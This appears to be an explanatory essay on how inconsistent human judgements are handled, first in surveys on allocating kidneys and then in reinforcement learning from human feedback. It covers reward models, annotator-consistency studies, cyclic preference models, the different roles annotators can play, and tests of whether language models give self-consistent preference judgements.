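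Ruth's explanation could also be wrong. Some psychologists think moral judgements come mainly from intuition, in which case she may have come up with her reasons afterwards. In the larger kidney survey, Keswani and colleagues asked people how important each detail had been to them. The people with the most stable answers showed the largest gap between the importance they reported and the importance their choices implied, apparently because they relied on few details but named more as important. The difference between groups was only borderline significant, and it disappeared when people ranked the details instead of scoring them. Still, it is a reason not to assume that someone who chooses consistently can explain her choices accurately.

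When a person's choice conflicts with her explanation, Liscio and colleagues would ask her about it, because the program may have misread the explanation. She could then correct the reading or, if it was right, reconsider her choice or add to her reasons. They suggest starting with the people whose choices and explanations differ most. In their tests, this order worked about as well as standard ways of deciding whom to ask first.

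### Do moral judgements deserve more correction than tastes?

Boerstler and colleagues write that wavering between a candy bar and a piece of fruit may not matter much, but nobody should allocate a kidney on a temporary mood or whim. They consider the reply that someone who wavers may be indifferent, in which case her way of deciding is stable. But the patients aren't indifferent to who gets the kidney. Boerstler and colleagues conclude that policies on such serious matters should not rest on surveys that ask people only once.

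This is a good argument for asking more carefully. Patient B could reasonably complain if he lost because Ruth was tired, or because the extra years he would gain appeared at the bottom of the screen. But the high stakes don't show which of her answers is right. If the designer follows her majority answer, B may lose because of which ten evenings she happened to take the survey.

A wrong correction is also worse when other people bear the consequences. If an interviewer wrongly changes Nadia's ranking of jobs, she can see the result and object. Ruth may never learn that a program has replaced her judgement, and the patient who loses the kidney can't know that she sometimes favoured him. A designer therefore needs better evidence to overrule a moral judgement than to overrule a taste.

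People may also change their answers because their values conflict. Ruth may believe both that extra years of life matter and that a patient's dependants matter, without knowing how much of one makes up for the other. If so, neither answer is a mistake, and discarding her four choices of B hides that she thinks he has a serious claim.

Choices alone can't show whether this is what happened. In the larger survey, some people relied on fewer details in later sessions. Keswani and colleagues point out that these people may have been tired, which would be a reason to disregard the change, or may have worked out what mattered to them, which would be a reason to follow it. A designer could learn more by asking Ruth for her reason at every sitting. If she misread a number on the days she chose B, he can correct those answers. If she says she no longer thinks the waiting list should count, he should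 use her later answers. But if she mentions the dependant when she chooses A and the extra years when she chooses B, and accepts both reasons on both days, he should record the conflict.

The hospital still has to give the kidney to someone, and it would normally consult many people besides Ruth. Combining their answers evens out some of the changes in individual answers, but may not settle a close case. A rough calculation from the figures for the pair above suggests that if the same 52 people answered just once, those changes would produce a majority for B about one time in four. The 53% for A is therefore a poor reason to prefer patients like A every time. The hospital could instead treat the two patients as having equal claims and decide between them by a lottery or another rule that it can defend to both.

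## How do AI systems trained on human comparisons treat inconsistent answers?

A hospital that asks the public about kidneys can see when opinion is nearly even and hold a lottery. Companies that train chatbots on people's judgements usually convert the judgements into scores first, and the scores hide whether anyone wavered. Their main method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, which Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes in four steps:

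1. *Annotators*, usually paid workers, compare several replies that a language model has written to the same request. They judge the replies by some standard, such as harmlessness.
2. If several annotators judged the same replies, the developers combine their judgements, for example by majority vote.
3. The developers fit a *reward model* to the judgements, which gives any possible reply a score.
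4. They adjust the language model so that it writes replies with higher scores.

The third step treats inconsistent answers as errors to correct. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) points out that developers assume a single true reward function exists and that people's answers reflect it "up to noise". Developers usually fit the scores with the Bradley-Terry formula, which can't represent a cycle, as *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) points out.

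Suppose an annotator compares three replies to a question about back pain. She prefers the thorough reply to the short one, the warm reply to the thorough one, and the short reply to the warm one. The scores that best fit her answers are equal for all three replies, so the reward model treats her as indifferent between them.

Now suppose Ines compares only the thorough reply and the short one, ten times, and picks the thorough one six times, the same split as Ruth's over the kidney. Nobody has asked Ines whether her four choices of the short reply were mistakes, but training that simply maximised the score would produce the thorough reply every time. Developers usually limit how far training can change the language model, so the result is less extreme in practice.

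### Do annotators give the same rating twice?

In most projects the developers would never learn that Ines had wavered, because an annotator rarely judges the same reply twice. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) therefore used two datasets in which the same person had rated similar material. These were PRISM, in which people rated a chatbot's replies, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot were on a scale from 0 to 100.

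A program turned each request into a list of numbers representing its meaning and scored how similar the lists were, with identical requests scoring 1. The researchers paired requests that scored at least 0.9 in PRISM and at least 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody rated the same request twice. They called one person's ratings of a pair inconsistent if they differed by 15 points or more.

| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
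|---|---|---|
| Pairs of ratings by the same person | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (20%) | 240 (36%) |

Many of these pairs may not be real conflicts, because the researchers matched PRISM's requests, while people were rating the replies. In 71 of the 136 inconsistent pairs, the request or the reply differed, so the person may have rated a good reply above a bad one. Only 44 pairs involved an identical reply from the same language model. The share of inconsistent pairs also depends heavily on which pairs the researchers include. In a wider pool of 43,933 PRISM pairs with the same similarity threshold, 55% were inconsistent.

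The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of requests. In four of them, Ghafouri and colleagues thought one request was more harmful. For example, they expected people to object more to a request for pupils' personal details than to one about how a school records grades. By the classification in their appendix, the ratings in about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" pairs differed by more than 15 points in the direction the researchers expected.

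The other three pairs are better evidence, because each contains two wordings of much the same request. Between the two wordings, 29% of people's ratings differed by more than 15 points, and 17% by more than 30. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. But the average rating for this pair also fell, from 80 to 65, so some people may have seen a difference in meaning that the researchers didn't. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent.

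The 15-point threshold also affects the result. Ghafouri and colleagues chose it because it is about one standard deviation of the shifts in an annotator's ratings. A threshold set this way will include many pairs in almost any dataset, since about a third of a bell-shaped distribution lies more than one standard deviation from its centre. The differences of more than 30 points are harder to attribute to the choice of threshold.

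### Ratings without an opinion

Ghafouri and colleagues then examined why, in 44 PRISM cases, the same person gave identical replies different ratings. They classed 25 as *non-attitudes*, a term from public opinion research for answers people give without having a view, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. One annotator rated the same friendly greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

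Another 14 cases were classed as preferences that people constructed on the spot. For example, one person rated a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54, perhaps because she found it balanced the first time and evasive the second. Four cases looked like misreadings, and one looked like a real opinion that hadn't yet settled.

These labels rest mainly on the researchers' judgement of the material. They typically chose "non-attitude" when a reply was clearly good or clearly bad and they couldn't think of a preference that would explain the different ratings. They put all 18 conflicts over greetings, thanks and similar exchanges in that group, largely because they reasoned that nobody has real preferences about such things. But an annotator might have rated the same greeting differently after comparing it with other things the chatbot had said, or after growing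 tired of it. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable preference can produce the same ratings.

How a developer should treat inconsistent answers depends on what causes the inconsistency. If Ines picks one reply over another in 75% of contexts because different considerations come to mind, Ghafouri and colleagues think it can be reasonable to train on her answers as a weak preference. They would exclude or give less weight to answers that reflect no preference, and they don't want a reward model to learn from the effects of wording or order. A standard noise model fits the same kind of score in all three cases.

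### Does filtering remove noise or lenient people?

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the least consistent annotators shifts the average rating. If inconsistency were only noise, removing them would just make the average more precise. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators rated requests as less harmful, by 13 points on average. Filtering out highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests.

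For this result they used a different measure of inconsistency. They sorted the requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of a person's ratings within a theme / average variance in random sets of her ratings of the same size.

A low ratio means that someone gives similar ratings to requests on the same theme. The ratio is a doubtful measure of consistency. Suppose two annotators rate the same five requests about cruelty to animals, and for each annotator, random sets of five ratings have an average variance of 1,000.

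| | Ratings | Average | Variance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90, 95, 95, 95, 100 | 95 | 10 | 0.01 |
| Ben | 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 | 60 | 800 | 0.80 |

Ben gets a much worse ratio, but he hasn't contradicted himself. If the requests range from a general question about cruelty to a request for help committing it, he is distinguishing between them more carefully than Ana. Removing him would raise the average rating. The link between inconsistency and leniency may therefore exist partly because people who separate mild requests from serious ones give lower ratings on average than people who rate a whole theme as harmful.

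In a simulation, the researchers repeatedly drew panels of five annotators and called a request harmful if a majority rated it above 50. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels drawn from the more consistent half of annotators changed the verdict on 17 requests, and panels drawn from the less consistent half changed it on 11. Close votes often change by chance when only five people decide, so these counts should be compared with the number of verdicts that change when a random half of the annotators is removed.

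Ghafouri and colleagues say it remains an open question whether filtering or weighting annotators produces a better reward model. Their cheapest proposal, repeating some items to see how often each annotator changes her mind, doesn't depend on the answer. A developer who buys 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each could repeat 5% of the items for another $250. Repetition won't reveal that two annotators interpret a question differently if each answers consistently. For example, one may always take "helpful" to mean informative and the other may always take it to mean comforting.

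### Changing the annotators to fit the model

Developers can also try to change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using a computer game in which a delivery vehicle loses a point for every move and gains a point for each coin and 50 points for reaching its destination. People saw two short paths from the same starting place and said which they preferred. A program then estimated the game's rewards from their answers.

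To do so, the program needs an assumption about how people compare paths. The most common assumption is that they go by *partial return*, the sum of the rewards along the part of the path they see. An alternative is *regret*, which measures how far each decision falls short of the best one available:

regret = sum over all moves of (value of the best possible play from here − value of making this move and then playing as well as possible).

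Suppose the destination is five moves away, so the best possible total is 50 − 5 = 45 points. Path A goes three moves towards it. Path B goes three moves away from it and picks up two coins, ending eight moves from the destination.

| | Partial return | Best total still possible | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path A | −3 | −3 + 48 = 45 | 0 |
| Path B | −3 + 2 = −1 | −1 + 42 = 41 | 4 |

Someone who judges by partial return will probably prefer B, while someone who judges by regret will probably prefer A. If the program is designed to assume partial return but people judge by regret, it will treat sensible answers as errors or learn the wrong rewards from them.

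Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of bringing people's answers closer to the assumption that they compare paths by partial return, or to the assumption that they compare them by regret. They showed people each path's partial return or regret, trained them to calculate it, or reworded the question. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" They instead asked which path had better immediate outcomes to encourage answers based on partial return, and which path reflected better decision-making to encourage answers based on regret.

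| What the researchers did | People in each group | Closer to partial return? | Closer to regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showed the figures | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Trained people | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Trained people in one game and tested them in another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Reworded the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | Not clearly |

The significance tests compare individual answers, so ten people who each judged 50 pairs count as 500 observations. Answers from one person tend to resemble each other, which makes the evidence for training and rewording weaker than it looks.

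The training in regret did not carry over to the second game, in which people guided a spaceship to Earth. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret and then learning new rules tired people out. People trained in regret reported more trouble concentrating than people trained in partial return. But untrained people already answered largely by regret, which left less room for improvement. Their answers fitted regret better than the answers of people trained in partial return fitted partial return. Partial return, which developers usually assume, was therefore less natural for these people than regret.

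Making people conform doesn't always help the program either. It generally learned better rewards from the changed answers, but it did worse after people had trained in partial return, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute to a technical difficulty in learning rewards under that assumption. Rewording questions can also have an unintended effect. In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, a question meant to encourage a third way of comparing paths moved people significantly towards regret instead.

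### Does only the expression change?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that their methods change how people express their preferences but not people's underlying reward function. This is easiest to accept for the reworded question, because someone can choose B for "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and A for "Which path reflects better decision-making?" without changing her mind. But a developer who asks about immediate outcomes shouldn't report the answers as what people prefer overall.

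The experiment can't show that the claim holds more generally, because the researchers taught everyone what the game rewards. Nobody arrived with her own view of what a coin was worth, so the training had no personal values to change. An annotator judging a chatbot's medical advice has no list of points to learn. If a developer trains Ines to judge a long conversation about back pain by the quality of the replies so far, she may come to care less about whether the patient ends up seeing a doctor. If she had no settled view of how to weigh the two, as the constructive view suggests, the training may give her one.

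The developer could test this by waiting a week, then asking trained and untrained annotators in neutral words which conversation they would want a friend to have had. If the groups differ, the annotator training has changed more than how people answered one question. For now the issue mostly concerns longer tasks, because developers usually train language models on single replies, where partial return and regret differ little.

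### Models that allow cycles

The opposite course is to change the model to fit the people. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* describes the *general preference model*, which researchers proposed in 2025. It gives a score to each pair of replies, and swapping the replies only changes the score's sign. In a simple version, each reply has two coordinates in place of one score, and the score of A against B is

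s(A, B) = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁.

The chance of choosing A over B is e^s / (1 + e^s). For example, this produces a cycle when three replies are spaced evenly around a circle.

| Reply | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Beats | Score of that pair | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | B | 0.87 | 70% |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | C | 0.87 | 70% |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 | A | 0.87 | 70% |

These are the choices of the man with the 70% cycle, whom the Bradley-Terry formula could predict no better than a coin toss.

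A developer still has to decide what the chatbot should do when every reply loses to another. *Nash learning from human feedback* treats the problem as a game between two players, each trying to pick the reply that people will prefer. The developer looks for a way of replying that no rival would beat more than half the time. With the 70% cycle, the solution is to give each of the three replies a third of the time. Any single reply then wins (50% + 70% + 30%) / 3 = 50% of the time against this mixture.

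The single score would also treat those three replies as equally good, so here the extra complexity changes little. It can matter more in cases without a cycle. Suppose annotators compare three other replies equally often, with these results:

| | Against D | Against E | Against F | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| E | 45% | – | 95% | 70% |
| F | 45% | 5% | – | 25% |

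The Bradley-Terry formula ranks E first because E wins most often overall. Conitzer and colleagues note that some standard versions of the training implicitly rank replies this way, which resembles the Borda count voting rule. Nash learning picks D, which wins a majority against each of the others. Neither choice is obviously right, since two of D's victories are narrow and someone who wants a reply that rarely loses badly might prefer E.

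A model that allows cycles also can't show whether any individual was inconsistent. Conitzer and colleagues give an example of 23 people, each with a consistent ranking of A, B and C. Twelve of them prefer A to B, 13 prefer B to C and 15 prefer C to A, so the majorities form a cycle that no one in the group holds. To find out whether Ines has cyclic preferences, the developer must keep her answers separate from everyone else's and ask her the same questions again.

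### What are annotators there to do?

Whether developers should keep or correct an answer also depends on why they asked for it. Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators. They may act as an *extension* of the designers, applying the designers' wishes to cases the designers have no time to judge. They may provide *evidence* about something, such as a medical fact or what a community finds offensive. Or they may have *authority* to decide how the system behaves, as a representative sample of the people it affects.

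Coyne writes mainly about annotators who disagree with the designers or with one another, but the distinction also helps with annotators who disagree with themselves.

| Role | Coyne's example | What to do if an annotator gives conflicting answers |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? | Use the answer the designers would have given |
| Evidence about facts | Is its advice about a dose of medicine correct? | Check the fact, and rely less on annotators who often waver |
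| Evidence about a community | Is it offensive to repeat rude words from a song? | Keep both answers, unless one was a slip, since mixed feelings may be part of what the community thinks |
| Authority | Should it say who won the 2020 US election, or refuse to answer? | Let her decide which answer stands |

Developers have used annotators in all these ways. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early model of this kind, its researchers wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences. They also tended to reject prospective annotators who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Anthropic mostly let its annotators decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, which Coyne interprets as treating them as evidence. In jury learning, whoever runs the system chooses which groups of annotators decide, and in what proportions. Coyne counts this as a form of authority.

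Annotators may answer inconsistently because they are unsure whose standards to apply. OpenAI's instructions asked them to make sure replies were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that an annotator can't tell from this whether to apply company policy, her own standards or those of her community. If she approves of a joke because she finds it funny and later rejects a similar one because she thinks a company wouldn't want it, she has answered two different questions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which people overrode their own judgement when they believed their answers would train a machine. In such cases, the developer should rewrite the instructions before removing any annotators.

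### Who benefits from a correction?

Conitzer and colleagues doubt that developers can always justify correcting answers. A correction assumes that some influence has hidden a person's true values, and they ask whether those values correspond to anything real. They also ask whether correction might remove valuable information, and whether someone could deliberately use it to discard inconvenient feedback.

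The PluriHarms study illustrates the last two concerns. A company that wanted a stricter chatbot could remove the "inconsistent" annotators, raise the average harm rating and describe the change as quality control. In the made-up example, it would lose Ben, whose ratings contained the most information about which requests were worse. A company could also cause this shift unintentionally, because filtering by consistency can sound neutral even when it favours one side.

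A company could guard against this by choosing its rule for removing annotators before checking how their removal would shift the ratings. It could also publish the verdicts with and without those annotators, as health researchers can do with their survey results. Outsiders could then see whether the choice of filter also affected how strict the chatbot was meant to be.

Whether designers can legitimately remove annotators for inconsistent answers depends on the annotators' role. If annotators are there to extend the designers' judgement, the designers may remove anyone they like, provided they say that the standards are their own. But if the company says that a representative public decided, removing people for inconsistency undermines that claim. Coyne warns that companies can use such claims to appear to share responsibility for a system while keeping control of it.

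### Asking a language model instead

Some developers replace annotators with a language model, which is cheaper and isn't subject to fatigue. Some programs instead describe a customer to a language model, ask what she would pay for various products, and then choose for her. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested whether the answers in this second use are consistent with each other. They gave six language models a description of someone's preferences and asked about flights, apartments and hotels in two ways.

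In one format, researchers asked a language model for the most a person would pay for an item. In the other, they described two items with their prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the two equally attractive. The two formats should agree if the value of an offer is the item's worth to the person minus its price. For example, suppose the model says that a traveller would pay up to $400 for a flight that costs $300, and up to $500 for one that costs $350. The first flight leaves her $100 better off and the second $150, so the second price would have to rise by $50 to make them equally attractive. If the model answers $120 in the second format, no single set of values fits its answers.

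Ford and colleagues asked each question many times and compared the averages, so random variation between answers can't explain the conflicts. They found large and lasting inconsistencies in all three kinds of product, especially between the two formats. They let each item have any value, so the conflicts don't come from a wrong assumption about how much people care about legroom or location. The test does assume that a dollar is worth the same to the traveller at every price, which is reasonable for small differences.

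People fail similar tests when they put a higher price on one of two bets but choose the other. A language model might therefore be imitating a human inconsistency, or it might be responding to the wording in a way that has nothing to do with the customer. Ford and colleagues measured only whether the answers agree with each other, so a model could pass their test and still misdescribe the customer's preferences.

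A language model's choices can also form a cycle if it uses different rankings on different occasions, as Nadia did in her three moods. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes that models may choose this way. Combining the choices can also make a preference look stable when it varies a lot between conversations. If a language model answering for Ines switches rankings like this, asking it a thousand times gives a precise average of its rankings, but the developer still has to ask Ines whether any of those rankings is hers.
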